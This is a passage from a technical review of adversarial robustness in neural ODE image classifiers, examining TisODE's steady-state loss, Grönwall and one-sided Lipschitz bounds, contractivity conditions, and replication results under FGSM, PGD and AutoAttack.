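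The shift identity turns this into a numerical limit. It implies that z(t) and z(t + T) are both trajectories of the same neural ODE. At t = 0, they are as far apart as z(0) and z(T), and at t = T they are as far apart as z(T) and z(2T). Grönwall's lower limit then gives

‖z(2T) − z(T)‖ ≥ e^(−LT) · ‖z(T) − z(0)‖

The steady-state loss for an input is at least as large as the left side, so it is at least e^(−LT) times the distance that the layer moves the input.

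Using a very short delay instead of T gives the corresponding result for speeds. Dividing both distances by the delay and letting it shrink to zero shows that the final speed is at least e^(−LT) times the initial speed. Kang and colleagues describe TisODE's constraint as similar to one of their own, which keeps the average initial speed small. By this bound, a low final speed implies a low initial speed if LT is small, but with LT = 5 the initial speed could be up to 148 times the final speed.

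The input at (1, 0) in the earlier example shows that the limit on the loss cannot be tightened. The layer moves this input by 0.993, and multiplying that distance by e^(−5) gives 0.0067, which is exactly the input's loss.

An input that moves a distance of 1 can have a loss below 0.01 only if LT is above 4.6, and Grönwall's bound then allows an expansion factor of 100 or more. So a network with a low loss must either move its inputs very little or have a large LT, for which the bound guarantees little. In Ortho-ODE, where LT is at most 1, the loss of this input could not fall below 0.37.

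A flow can also contract when LT is large, as in the dynamics that shrink both coordinates, but neither L nor the loss on a single trajectory is enough to prove that it does.

These limits hold for exact solutions, but a computed trajectory can reach an equilibrium. For example, with dz/dt = −10z, one Euler step of size 0.1 moves any starting point to the equilibrium at z = 0.

A later method has a more demanding version of the same difficulty. Luo, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *FxTS-Net*, train trajectories to reach a target state within a fixed time and stay there. Let V be half the squared distance from the target. Their condition is

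dV/dt ≤ −α₁ · V^(1 + 1/μ) − α₂ · V^(1 − 1/μ)

where α₁ and α₂ are positive and μ is greater than 1. It guarantees arrival within a time of μπ / (2√(α₁α₂)). With μ = 2 and α₁ = α₂ = π, for example, this time is 1. The last term of the condition then requires every state to approach the target at a speed of at least π/√2, or about 2.2, however close it already is.

But Luo and colleagues also assume that their networks are Lipschitz. For two states on opposite sides of the target, each at distance r from it, the condition requires velocities that differ by at least 4.4, while a Lipschitz constant L allows a difference of at most 2rL. With L = 5, this is impossible when r is below 0.44, so the condition cannot hold at every state around the target. Their training loss penalises violations only at sampled states, so it can still steer trajectories towards the target even though the exact guarantee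 does not hold everywhere.

### Noisy training images

The best defense of TisODE is that training can also apply the steady-state loss to noisy copies of the images. These copies start at points that are not on the original trajectories, so their losses contain information about other directions.

In the example that stretches y, a noisy copy that starts at (1, 0.01) reaches y = 1.48 at time T and y = 220 at 2T. Its steady-state loss is about 219, compared with 0.007 for the original. With a weight of 0.1, this adds 22 to the training objective, whereas guessing evenly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3. Even an offset of 0.0001 in y produces a steady-state loss of 2.2. Random noise almost always has some component in the direction of growth, so the penalty would strongly push training to remove this instability.

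In their main experiments, Yan and colleagues trained every model on the original images together with copies that contained Gaussian noise. For MNIST, the standard deviation of the noise was 50, 75 or 100 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. Their formula for the steady-state loss sums over the training set, which most naturally includes the noisy copies. They do not state this explicitly, but readers can check their published code.

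In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the models trained on original images only, so the steady-state penalty covered no noisy inputs. TisODE still scored slightly higher than the ordinary ODENet under attack, so noisy samples cannot explain all of its advantage. In an MNIST experiment, the models trained with adversarial examples made by FGSM. If the penalty covered these images, it sampled directions known to be harmful. This experiment produced TisODE's largest reported lead over an ODENet, 78.9% against 12.3% under PGD with a budget of 0.3.

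Gaussian noise tests harmful directions less thoroughly than an adversarial attack does. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the noise added to the MNIST images typically moves an image by 0.2 to 0.4 along any particular direction, while an attack with a max-norm budget of 0.3 can move it by up to 8.4 along a single direction. Noise is likely to reveal an instability that grows steadily from a tiny displacement, but it may miss one that begins farther from the image.

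A more basic problem is that the steady-state loss treats each trajectory separately. It is low if the original and the noisy copy both come to rest, even if they rest far apart. Consider

dx/dt = −5(x − 100y), dy/dt = 0

Every point on the line x = 100y is an equilibrium, and every other state moves horizontally towards this line. With T = 1, an input at (0, 0) does not move, while a noisy copy at (0, 0.01) ends at (0.993, 0.01). The flow expands the perturbation 99-fold, but the noisy copy's loss is only 0.007. No starting point within 0.01 of the origin has a loss above 0.007, so applying the loss to more noisy copies of this size would not reveal this expansion.

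Something similar can happen if each class has its own stable point. The system dz/dt = 10(z − z³) with T = 1, a faster version of an earlier example, sends inputs at 0.01 and −0.01 very close to 1 and −1, respectively. Each has a steady-state loss of about 0.00001. The loss exceeds 0.01 only for inputs within about 0.0003 of the unstable point at 0, where noisy copies would rarely land.

The *region of attraction* of an equilibrium is the set of states that flow to it. In this example, the regions of −1 and 1 meet at 0, so the input at 0.01 withstands only perturbations of less than 0.01 towards 0, no matter how fully its trajectory settles. Luo, Zou and Huang (2025) argue in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* that methods for stabilising neural ODEs often produce regions of attraction that don't match the classifier's decision boundaries. They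 list TisODE among the heuristic approaches that improve test results but don't formally guarantee robustness.

FxTS-Net does use noise to compare trajectories. Luo and colleagues add random noise to the extracted features and measure how far the resulting trajectories are from a target, which they compute from the correct label and the end state of the clean input. A noisy copy that settles away from this target incurs a penalty, even if it is completely still.

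TisODE makes this comparison only indirectly. The classification loss on a noisy image encourages the network to give it the same label as the original, which requires both end states to be on the same side of the decision boundary. But Yan and colleagues also trained their ordinary ODENets on noisy images, so the classification loss encouraged the same result in those networks without the steady-state loss.

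## Conditions that do limit the growth of perturbations

Grönwall's inequality limits how fast neighbouring trajectories separate, which non-crossing and a low final speed do not. Its bound does not depend on the direction of the difference between the trajectories' velocities. A condition that uses this direction gives a tighter bound and can guarantee that perturbations shrink.

### A growth rate that can be negative

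Let r be the distance between two trajectories z₁ and z₂ of the same neural ODE. Only the part of their relative velocity that points along the line joining them changes r. The rest turns the line without changing its length. The *one-sided Lipschitz condition*, from which De Marinis and colleagues start in their work on weight perturbation, limits just the part that matters. It holds with constant δ if, for all states x and y and every time t,

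⟨f(x, t) − f(y, t), x − y⟩ ≤ δ · ‖x − y‖²

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching coordinates of two vectors and adds up the results. The limit on r follows in three steps:

1. The derivative of r² is twice the inner product of the relative velocity with z₁ − z₂. By the condition, it is at most 2δ · r².
2. The derivative of r² is also 2r · dr/dt. Dividing by 2r gives dr/dt ≤ δ · r. The division is legitimate because r is never zero, which is the one place where the argument uses non-crossing.
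3. As in the derivation of Grönwall's upper limit, e^(−δt) · r therefore never increases, and r(T) ≤ e^(δT) · r(0).

This is Grönwall's bound with δ in place of L. The smallest valid δ is never larger than L, and unlike L it can be zero or negative. For dz/dt = −5z, L is 5 but δ is −5, so at T = 1 the bound is 0.0067, which is the exact expansion factor. For the half-turn of the plane, the relative velocity is always perpendicular to the line between the states, so δ is 0 and the bound is 1, compared with Grönwall's 23.1. For dz/dt = z − z³, the slope of the right-hand side never exceeds 1, so δ = 1 and the expansion factor at T = 5 is at most e⁵, or 148.

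The condition only needs to hold on a part of the state space that contains both trajectories and the straight lines between them. In the last example, the trajectories from 0.80 and 0.82 stay between 0.8 and 1, where the slope is at most −0.92. The distance between them therefore shrinks to at most 1% of its initial value by T = 5.

When the state has several coordinates, δ comes from the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of the dynamics. J is the sum of a symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, and a part that only rotates small perturbations. The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is therefore the fastest instantaneous rate at which a small perturbation can grow. This eigenvalue is the *logarithmic norm* of J for Euclidean distance, written μ(J). If μ(J) is at most δ at every state and time, the one-sided Lipschitz condition holds with that δ, because the difference in velocity between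 two states adds up the effect of J along the line between them.

A more general definition, which De Marinis and colleagues give in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, works for other ways of measuring distance too:

μ(J) = limit of (‖I + hJ‖ − 1) / h as h shrinks to zero

Here ‖I + hJ‖ is the largest factor by which one Euler step of size h can lengthen a small perturbation. For J = −5 and small h, this factor is 1 − 5h, so μ(J) = −5. The limit h → 0 matters because larger steps can expand distances even when δ is negative, as they did with dz/dt = −25z.

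### Why stable equilibria are not enough

An equilibrium is stable in the sense that Kang and colleagues use if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there has a negative real part. States close to it then eventually return to it. A classifier, however, reads the state at a fixed time T, and by then a perturbation may have grown considerably. Consider

dx/dt = −x + 20y, dy/dt = −y

Both eigenvalues are −1, and every trajectory approaches the equilibrium at the origin. The exact solution is

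x(t) = (x(0) + 20t · y(0)) · e^(−t), y(t) = y(0) · e^(−t)

Now perturb an input at the origin to (0, 0.01):

| t | x | y | Distance from the origin, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.0061 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 0.074 | 0.0037 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.0005 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.00007 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.00009 | 0.0000005 | 0.009 |

The perturbation in y also perturbs x before it decays. The growth peaks at about T = 1, the usual integration time, and the perturbation stays above its initial size until about t = 4.5. Replacing the 20 with 200 makes the growth at T = 1 about 74-fold without changing either eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues do not limit the growth at a fixed T.

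The logarithmic norm does show that perturbations can grow. The symmetric part of the Jacobian has −1 on the diagonal and 10 off it, so its eigenvalues are 9 and −11, and δ = 9. The resulting bound at T = 1 is e⁹, or about 8,103. This bound is valid but very loose, because a perturbation that initially grows at rate 9 soon turns toward a direction where it grows more slowly. Grönwall's bound is looser still, at about 510 million.

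### Contractive dynamics

Temporary growth of this kind is impossible if δ is negative. In Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, the dynamics are *contractive* with rate ρ > 0 if any two trajectories satisfy

‖z₁(t) − z₂(t)‖ ≤ e^(−ρt) · ‖z₁(0) − z₂(0)‖

at every time up to T. They remark that asymptotic stability, which only requires perturbed states to converge in the end, may be the wrong property for robustness, since the distance between two trajectories can be arbitrarily large after a finite time. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (2016) contains an extreme example, in which all trajectories converge to a single one but no function of the initial distance limits how far apart two states can be after one step.

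A more common definition of contraction puts a constant C in front of the exponential, which makes a large difference at finite T. The example with the 20 satisfies this looser definition with C = 20 and ρ = 0.5, even though it expands a perturbation 7.4-fold. Zakwan and colleagues set C = 1, which rules the example out.

To check for contraction, they require every eigenvalue of J + Jᵀ to be below −ρ. The logarithmic norm is half the largest of these eigenvalues, so by the derivation above the test guarantees a rate of ρ/2 rather than the ρ they state. Computing this test during training is expensive, and a penalty based on it would constrain only the sampled states, much like Kuehn and Wöhrer's penalty on FTLEs. For dynamics of the form σ(Wz + b), where σ is an activation function with slopes between 0.1 and 1, they derive a sufficient condition on the weights alone. Every diagonal entry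 of W must be negative, and

0.2 · |Wᵢᵢ| > ρ + the sum of |Wᵢⱼ| + |Wⱼᵢ| over all j other than i

Each coordinate must damp its own perturbations more strongly than the other coordinates can amplify them. If the weights meet this condition, the flow contracts everywhere, including at states that no training image reaches.

Zakwan and colleagues turned the condition into a training penalty for convolutional dynamics and trained ten networks with it and ten without. On MNIST, mean accuracy on unperturbed images was 98% either way, but the penalty raised accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03 from 36% to 66%. On FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, mean accuracy was 88% either way on unperturbed images and rose from 11% to 26% under the same attack. They used T = 0.1 and ρ = 2, for which the condition guarantees that perturbations shrink by at least 10%. Varying ρ from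 0.1 to 15 barely changed mean accuracy on MNIST, so preventing growth may matter more than shrinking perturbations strongly. However, the penalty only encourages contraction, and they don't report whether the trained weights met the condition.

### Kang and colleagues' conditions

Kang and colleagues add two conditions to a limit on speed that resembles TisODE's steady-state constraint. Let J be the Jacobian at an image's starting point z(0). On average over the images, they require:

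- **Small velocity:** the length of f(z(0)) is below a small number ε, so that features lie close to equilibria.
- **Negative diagonal:** every diagonal entry of J is negative.
- **Diagonal dominance:** in every row of J, the diagonal entry is larger in absolute value than the other entries' absolute values combined.

Requiring only a small velocity would still allow the identity map. Wherever J has a negative, dominant diagonal, all its eigenvalues have negative real parts by a standard theorem. Training can therefore aim for stability without computing the eigenvalues, which would be slow for a large matrix.

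If the two conditions on J held at every state, the equilibria would be stable and the flow would also contract distances, measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate. For this distance, the logarithmic norm of J is the largest value, over all rows, of the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries, and the two conditions together make it negative. The Euclidean distance could still grow, but by at most a factor of the square root of the number of coordinates. The example with temporary growth violates diagonal dominance because its first row contains −1 and 20.

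Kang and colleagues impose the conditions only on average and only at the starting points, which is a much weaker requirement. Take dz/dt = z − z³ again and suppose the images' features are split equally among −1, 0 and 1. The velocity is zero at all three points, and the slopes there are −2, 1 and −2, which average −1. Diagonal dominance holds automatically because a single coordinate gives no off-diagonal entries. All three conditions therefore hold, but very small perturbations of the features at 0 grow 148-fold by T = 5.

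In practice, Kang and colleagues also sum the diagonal entries over all coordinates before applying the penalty, so strong damping in one coordinate can offset growth in another. The eigenvalues they plotted for their trained network all had negative real parts, whereas many of an ordinary neural ODE's did not. But negative real parts at the starting points do not rule out temporary growth.

One might hope to make every possible feature a stable equilibrium. Kang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the features fill an open region, meaning one that contains a small ball around each of its points, with a continuous probability distribution:

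1. Suppose that f is continuous and is zero at almost every feature in the region.
2. If f were non-zero at some point of the region, continuity would make it non-zero throughout a small ball around that point. The ball contains features with positive probability, which contradicts the assumption. So f is zero everywhere in the region.
3. A function that is zero throughout an open region has zero derivatives there. All eigenvalues of J are then zero rather than negative, so none of the equilibria is stable.

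The underlying reason is simple. A stable equilibrium attracts its neighbours, so the neighbours have to move and can't be equilibria themselves.

This obstacle does not arise for a finite set of training features, and Kang and colleagues show that some f makes them all stable equilibria. Luo and colleagues object that this is the wrong goal, because a perturbed image needs to reach the region of the correct class rather than return to the features of one particular image.

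For continuous regions, Kang and colleagues require only that each class have at least one stable equilibrium. Their proof uses the dynamics f(z) = −β(z − c) around a chosen point c in each class's region, with β small enough to keep the velocity below ε. These dynamics satisfy all three conditions but may improve robustness very little. If a class extends a distance of 1 from c and ε is 0.01, β can be at most about 0.01. With T = 5, the default in their experiments, the flow then removes only 5% of a perturbation. Requiring small velocities therefore limits contraction over large distances but still allows strong contraction between states that are very close together.

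Kang and colleagues also tried the dynamics f(z) = −CCᵀz, where C is a trainable matrix. Because −CCᵀ is symmetric and has no positive eigenvalues, δ is at most 0 and the flow never expands distances. On CIFAR-10, this network had 29.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 18.8% for linear dynamics without the restriction, and lost only 0.4 points on unperturbed images. Both networks had a fixed last layer designed to keep the classes far apart. With an ordinary trainable last layer, the non-expanding flow had only 5.6% accuracy under PGD, so robustness depended on the last layer as well as on the flow.

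Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that the full method's robustness on CIFAR-10 was overstated. They measured 52.2% robust accuracy instead of the reported 57.76%. The underlying network without the neural ODE did better, at 53.9%.

### The cost in accuracy

De Marinis and colleagues' weight-perturbation method controls δ directly. The dynamics are a single layer, σ(Az + b), where the slopes of σ again lie between 0.1 and 1. The Jacobian at any state is DA, where D is the diagonal matrix of the slopes at each coordinate, and δ is defined as the largest value of μ(DA) over all permitted combinations of slopes.

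Checking A alone does not establish contractivity, because the logarithmic norm μ(DA) can be positive even when μ(A) is negative. For example, if A has the rows (−1, −3) and (3, −1), then μ(A) = −1, but μ(DA) ≈ 0.87 when the activation slopes are 0.1 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second. *Contractivity of neural ODEs* (2024) presents a method for finding how far the slopes can range before μ(DA) exceeds a chosen value, usually 0.

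De Marinis and colleagues observe in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* that ordinary training produces a positive δ. A plain model trained on MNIST had δ ≈ 4.65, so with T = 1 its flow could expand distances up to 104.6-fold. A small model that classified the two moons perfectly had δ ≈ 8.45. Calling such models intrinsically expansive, as they do, slightly overstates the result, because δ is a maximum over all combinations of slopes, including some that perhaps no input produces. The earlier example with δ = 9 expanded distances only 7.4-fold.

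To lower δ to a chosen value, De Marinis and colleagues train the network normally and then compute the smallest change to A that achieves this value. Keeping the change small limits how far the flow's output can move from its original output. They then freeze the new A and retrain the other parameters, which roughly doubles the training time. During retraining, they hold the norms of the layers before the neural ODE at their earlier values and the norm of the last layer at 1, so that these layers cannot undo the limit on the flow.

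*Approximation properties of neural ODEs* includes results on MNIST for many values of δ. The attack is FGSM, and all accuracies are in per cent:

| δ | Largest possible expansion by the flow | No attack | Budget 0.04 | Budget 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.65 (plain model) | 104.6 | 97.7 | 74.7 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 97.7 | 76.1 | 14.6 |
| 1.4 | 4.06 | 97.7 | 80.9 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 97.7 | 85.8 | 27.7 |
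| 0 | 1 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 55.8 |
| −0.4 | 0.67 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 60.8 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 93.1 | 84.7 | 55.2 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 90.3 | 81.0 | 54.1 |

Lowering δ from 4.65 to 2 makes the bound 14 times smaller but hardly changes accuracy under attack. Much of the original bound was probably slack, so removing it did not affect the perturbations that cause misclassification. The large gains in accuracy under attack come between δ = 2 and δ = 0, where accuracy on unperturbed images falls by less than one point. Below δ = −0.4, accuracy falls both with and without an attack. Because the last layer has a fixed norm, a strongly contractive flow shrinks the differences between classes along with the perturbations.

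The published comparison on four datasets seems to show no cost at all:

| Dataset | FGSM budget | Plain, no attack | Plain, attacked | Stabilised, no attack | Stabilised, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.10 | 97.7 | 14.3 | 97.7 | 61.9 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.06 | 88.2 | 10.9 | 88.4 | 44.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 74.6 | 32.1 | 76.2 | 47.3 |
| SVHN | 0.012 | 91.7 | 28.2 | 92.2 | 53.3 |

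However, De Marinis and colleagues choose the best δ separately for each budget, including zero, so the two stabilised figures in the same row can belong to different networks. On MNIST, the results for individual values of δ suggest that the 97.7% comes from a network with δ near 1.4 and the 61.9% from one with δ near −0.4. The second network would be about two points less accurate than the first on unperturbed images. The attack also used only a single gradient step, so stronger attacks could lower all the accuracies measured under attack.

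The loss of accuracy depends on how one imposes the limit. De Marinis and colleagues compared their method with dynamics of the form −Aᵀσ(Az + b), which cannot expand distances whatever the weights. On MNIST, this network reached 90.2% accuracy without an attack and 55.6% at an attack budget of 0.10, both lower than the network with δ = −0.4. On CIFAR-10 it reached 75.2%, against 74.6% for the plain model, and on SVHN it scored about one point below the plain model.

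## What accuracy under attack shows

In Yan and colleagues' tests, ODENets withstood every attack better than convolutional networks did, and TisODE usually did slightly better than ODENets. Neither theoretical argument explains these results, so the measurements have to be assessed separately. Other groups found smaller differences, and strong attacks reduced the accuracy of most of the networks to nearly zero.

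### The original experiments

Yan and colleagues used MNIST, SVHN and ImgNet10, a set of photographs they assembled from ten ImageNet categories such as dogs, cars and bridges. ImgNet10 has 3,000 training images and 300 test images per category, at 128 × 128 pixels.

The convolutional network (CNN) and the ODENet differed only in their middle part. Each had about 140,000 parameters for MNIST and SVHN and 280,000 for ImgNet10. The CNN passed the features through its residual layers once. The ODENet used the same layers as its dynamics, with time as an extra input channel, and took ten Euler steps of 0.1. Both had the same training schedule and weight decay, and each result is the mean of three training runs with different random seeds.

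In the first experiment, the networks trained only on unperturbed images and reached about 99.5% accuracy on MNIST, 95% on SVHN and 80% on ImgNet10. The table gives percentage accuracy on perturbed images, with standard deviations. Noise levels are on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, and attack budgets are in the max norm on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and perturbation | CNN | ODENet |
|---|---|---|
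| MNIST, Gaussian noise, 100 | 56.4 ± 5.6 | 73.2 ± 8.6 |
| MNIST, FGSM, 0.3 | 24.0 ± 8.9 | 42.1 ± 2.4 |
| SVHN, Gaussian noise, 35 | 60.9 ± 3.9 | 78.2 ± 2.1 |
| SVHN, FGSM, 5/255 | 13.7 ± 1.9 | 43.0 ± 1.3 |
| ImgNet10, Gaussian noise, 25 | 40.8 ± 2.7 | 48.7 ± 2.6 |
| ImgNet10, FGSM, 8/255 | 18.1 ± 0.7 | 27.2 ± 1.1 |

Adding random noise requires no gradient, so gradient masking cannot have inflated the noise results. These ODENets were less sensitive to noise than the CNNs, whatever the reason.

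In the second experiment, the networks also trained on noisy images. Yan and colleagues added PGD to the attacks and later put TisODE through the same tests:

| Dataset and attack | CNN | ODENet | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, 0.3 | 54.2 ± 1.1 | 71.5 ± 1.1 | 75.7 ± 1.4 |
| MNIST, PGD, 0.2 | 32.9 ± 3.7 | 64.7 ± 1.8 | 67.4 ± 1.5 |
| MNIST, PGD, 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.0 ± 0.2 | 13.2 ± 1.0 |
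| SVHN, FGSM, 5/255 | 25.3 ± 0.6 | 49.4 ± 1.0 | 51.6 ± 1.2 |
| SVHN, PGD, 5/255 | 14.0 ± 0.5 | 27.2 ± 1.4 | 28.2 ± 0.3 |
| ImgNet10, FGSM, 5/255 | 40.9 ± 1.8 | 42.0 ± 0.4 | 44.3 ± 0.7 |
| ImgNet10, PGD, 5/255 | 11.2 ± 1.2 | 12.3 ± 0.6 | 14.5 ± 1.1 |

On ImgNet10, the ODENet's lead over the CNN was only 1.1 to 2.3 points under the four attacks, compared with 13 to 24 points on SVHN. The non-crossing property does not depend on the dataset, so it cannot explain this difference. The CNN's architecture may matter, because the middle of the ImgNet10 CNN had three residual blocks, while the smaller CNNs had only one.

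TisODE's gains over the ODENet were small, ranging from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points across all twelve combinations of dataset and attack. All twelve gains were positive, but this is weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be, because the four attacks on each dataset targeted the same few trained networks. Under Gaussian noise, TisODE and the ODENet were about equally accurate, at 99.6% and 99.4% on MNIST and 94.9% and 95.1% on SVHN. Yan and colleagues did not test time-invariant dynamics without the steady-state loss, so we can't tell which of the two changes produced the gains.

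In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, the models were trained on unperturbed images and attacked only with FGSM. At a budget of 8/255, the CNN scored 24.3%, the ODENet 31.2% and TisODE 33.6%. At 10/255, TisODE's lead over the ODENet fell to 0.8 points.

### Repeating a residual block

The main comparison matched the number of parameters but not the amount of computation. On MNIST and SVHN, the ODENet applied its middle layers ten times and the CNN applied them once. Yan and colleagues addressed this with the control experiment described earlier, in which a residual network applied one block 20 times with the same weights and a neural ODE took 20 Euler steps of 0.05. Setting those results beside the main ones shows how much the repetition contributed. All four networks trained on unperturbed MNIST images:

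| Network | FGSM, 0.15 | FGSM, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, one residual block | 63.4 | 24.0 |
| CNN, the same block 20 times | 81.9 | 49.7 |
| ODENet, 10 steps | 83.5 | 42.1 |
| ODENet, 20 steps | 87.5 | 53.4 |

At a budget of 0.3, repeating the block raised the CNN's accuracy by about 26 points, more than the ODENet's 18-point lead in the main experiment. The repeated-block network beat the ten-step ODENet and trailed the 20-step version by 3.7 points. Yan and colleagues gave no standard deviations for the control, but the CNN's accuracy at this budget had a standard deviation of 8.9 points in the main experiment, so the 3.7-point gap could be due to chance.

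Noise in the training data also affected accuracy more than the choice of architecture did. Under PGD with a budget of 0.2, the one-block CNN trained with noise had 32.9% accuracy, while the 20-step neural ODE trained without noise had 11.8%.

A separate study from 2019 compared neural ODEs with a deeper residual network. Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues, in *On the Robustness to Adversarial Examples of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*, trained three types of classifier:

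- **Residual network:** eight residual blocks, each with its own weights.
- **Mixed network:** the first two of those blocks, followed by one neural ODE in place of the other six.
- **ODE-only network:** a single convolution followed by a neural ODE that does almost all the processing.

They attacked these networks with ten steps of PGD and reported how often the attack succeeded on images that the network had originally classified correctly. Converted to accuracy in per cent, for max-norm budgets and the most precise solver setting, the results were:

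| Dataset and budget | Residual | Mixed | ODE-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 68 | 69 | 88 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 19 | 21 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixed network has the same three-part layout as an ODENet, and it was almost exactly as vulnerable as the residual network. This fits the shared-weight control, where most of the neural ODE's advantage disappeared once the network it was compared with had more than one block.

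The ODE-only network did better than the residual network at small attack budgets. But it also had far fewer parameters (80,000 against 600,000 on MNIST) and misclassified more unperturbed CIFAR-10 images (9.1% against 7.3%). These differences make it unclear how much of its advantage came from continuous dynamics.

### Training on adversarial examples

The strongest evidence for TisODE comes from an MNIST experiment in which Yan and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3, generating new ones throughout training. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

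| Perturbation | CNN | ODENet | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 100 | 58.0 | 84.2 | 87.9 |
| FGSM, 0.3 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| FGSM, 0.5 | 21.1 | 36.0 | 66.5 |
| PGD, 0.3 | 5.3 | 12.3 | 78.9 |

Training made the CNN and the ODENet robust to the attack used in training and to little else. FGSM takes a single step, so it fails if a network has learned to produce a misleading gradient at the original image. Adversarial examples still exist nearby, and PGD finds them by recomputing the gradient at each step. TisODE seems to have avoided this failure. Its 78.9% accuracy is also plausible, since Mądry and colleagues reached about 89% at the same budget by training on PGD examples.

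However, Yan and colleagues reported no standard deviations for this experiment. Training on one-step attacks can work in one run and collapse in another, so even a gap this large could be due to chance.

The results at a budget of 0.5 are another reason for caution. As in Chu and colleagues' experiment, an attacker with this budget can turn every image into the same grey, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed about 11%. TisODE's 66.5% therefore mostly reflects how badly FGSM failed. If the network's gradients make FGSM fail this badly, they might also weaken PGD. Training the network several more times and testing each run with AutoAttack would show whether the 78.9% is real.

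Yan and colleagues also combined TisODE with two existing defences, using networks trained on noisy images. The first defence filters the features just before the last layer. With this filter, the CNN had 8.2% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with a budget of 0.3, and TisODE had 28.2%. The second defence randomly resizes and pads each image. With it, the CNN had 55.5% accuracy under the same attack, and TisODE had 66.0%.

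The figures for random resizing are hard to trust. Each run of the network uses a different random draw, so a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. Athalye and colleagues had already broken this defence by averaging the gradient over many draws. An ordinary PGD attack can therefore make both networks look much more robust than they are.

### Tests of TisODE by other groups

Kang and colleagues trained a plain neural ODE and TisODE on MNIST without noisy or adversarial images. The networks had four convolutional layers, like the originals, but used a fifth-order Runge–Kutta solver. Under 20 steps of PGD with a max-norm budget of 0.3, the plain neural ODE kept 0.29% accuracy and TisODE 0.4%. Under FGSM with the same budget, TisODE was clearly more accurate, at 45.9% against 31.4%.

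This comparison between the two neural ODEs is fair because they had the same extractor, solver and training data. The 0.4% is not directly comparable with TisODE's 13.2% in the original paper, which came from networks trained on noisy images. Allowing for this difference, the two papers agree fairly well. In the original paper's control, the accuracy of a neural ODE also trained without noise had already fallen to 11.8% at the smaller budget of 0.2.

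Kang and colleagues then placed the neural ODE after much larger extractors. Accuracies are again in per cent:

| Dataset and attack | No neural ODE | Neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD, 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.56 | 1.82 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 0.1 | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD, 0.1 | 2.39 | 3.36 | 6.82 |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack, Euclidean 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 4.06 |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. For the two PGD tests on colour photographs, the budget of 0.1 seems to apply to rescaled pixel values. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, it would be about 0.02, or 5/255. The integration time was 10 for the AutoAttack test and 5 for the others.

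The order of the three networks is the same in every row, but the differences are tiny, and some are uncertain because the paper's text and tables don't match. For example, the text gives TisODE 3.44% under PGD on CIFAR-100, while the table gives 6.82%. The text also puts every competing model below 3% under AutoAttack, which doesn't match the tables either.

These experiments are good evidence that TisODE does not make a large classifier robust. They are weaker evidence about the small networks in the original paper, because they test adding a neural ODE to an already powerful feature extractor, whereas the neural ODE in the original MNIST network contained half of the convolutional layers.

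Purohit's 2023 study also tested TisODE, and its MNIST results almost match the original ones. Under PGD with a budget of 0.2, his residual network, neural ODE and TisODE scored 32.67%, 64.89% and 67.47%, compared with 32.9%, 64.7% and 67.4% originally. Such close agreement is surprising, because he used a ten-layer residual network, no weight decay and a different form of data augmentation. The study adds little as an independent replication, particularly given the problems with his attack budgets described earlier.

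His tests of TisODE seem to be the most recent published. Newer papers on robust neural ODEs often cite TisODE but compare their own methods with others. De Marinis and colleagues, for example, compared theirs with a design based on Kang and colleagues' last layer and a neural ODE that cannot expand distances.

Luo and colleagues' 2025 paper on aligned stability also left out TisODE, but it compared a plain neural ODE with a ResNet-18, using the same ResNet-18 feature extractor for both. Averaged over five attacks at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, the neural ODE scored 40.76% on CIFAR-10 and 66.14% on SVHN, while the ResNet scored 40.26% and 65.61%. Under eight kinds of random corruption, including noise, blur and changes in contrast, the average gap was below one percentage point on each of four datasets.

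The averages overstate the robustness of both networks. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet had 39.66% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 but 52.48% under PGD, which should be the stronger attack. Doubling the PGD budget lowered its accuracy only to 51.97%. Both results are signs of gradient masking. Jitter, the most effective attack, lowered accuracy at 16/255 to 6.90% for the ResNet and 7.02% for the neural ODE, so the two were nearly tied under this attack too.

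### Solvers with fixed and adaptive steps

Huang and colleagues tested whether the robustness of neural ODEs depends on the solver. They trained plain ODENets on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images with no weight decay, then attacked them with PGD in steps of 0.003 and a max-norm budget of 0.031:

| Solver | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, step size 1 | 87.04 | 0 | 0 |
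| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, step size 1 | 87.78 | 0 | 0 |
| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41 | 42.69 | 13.14 |
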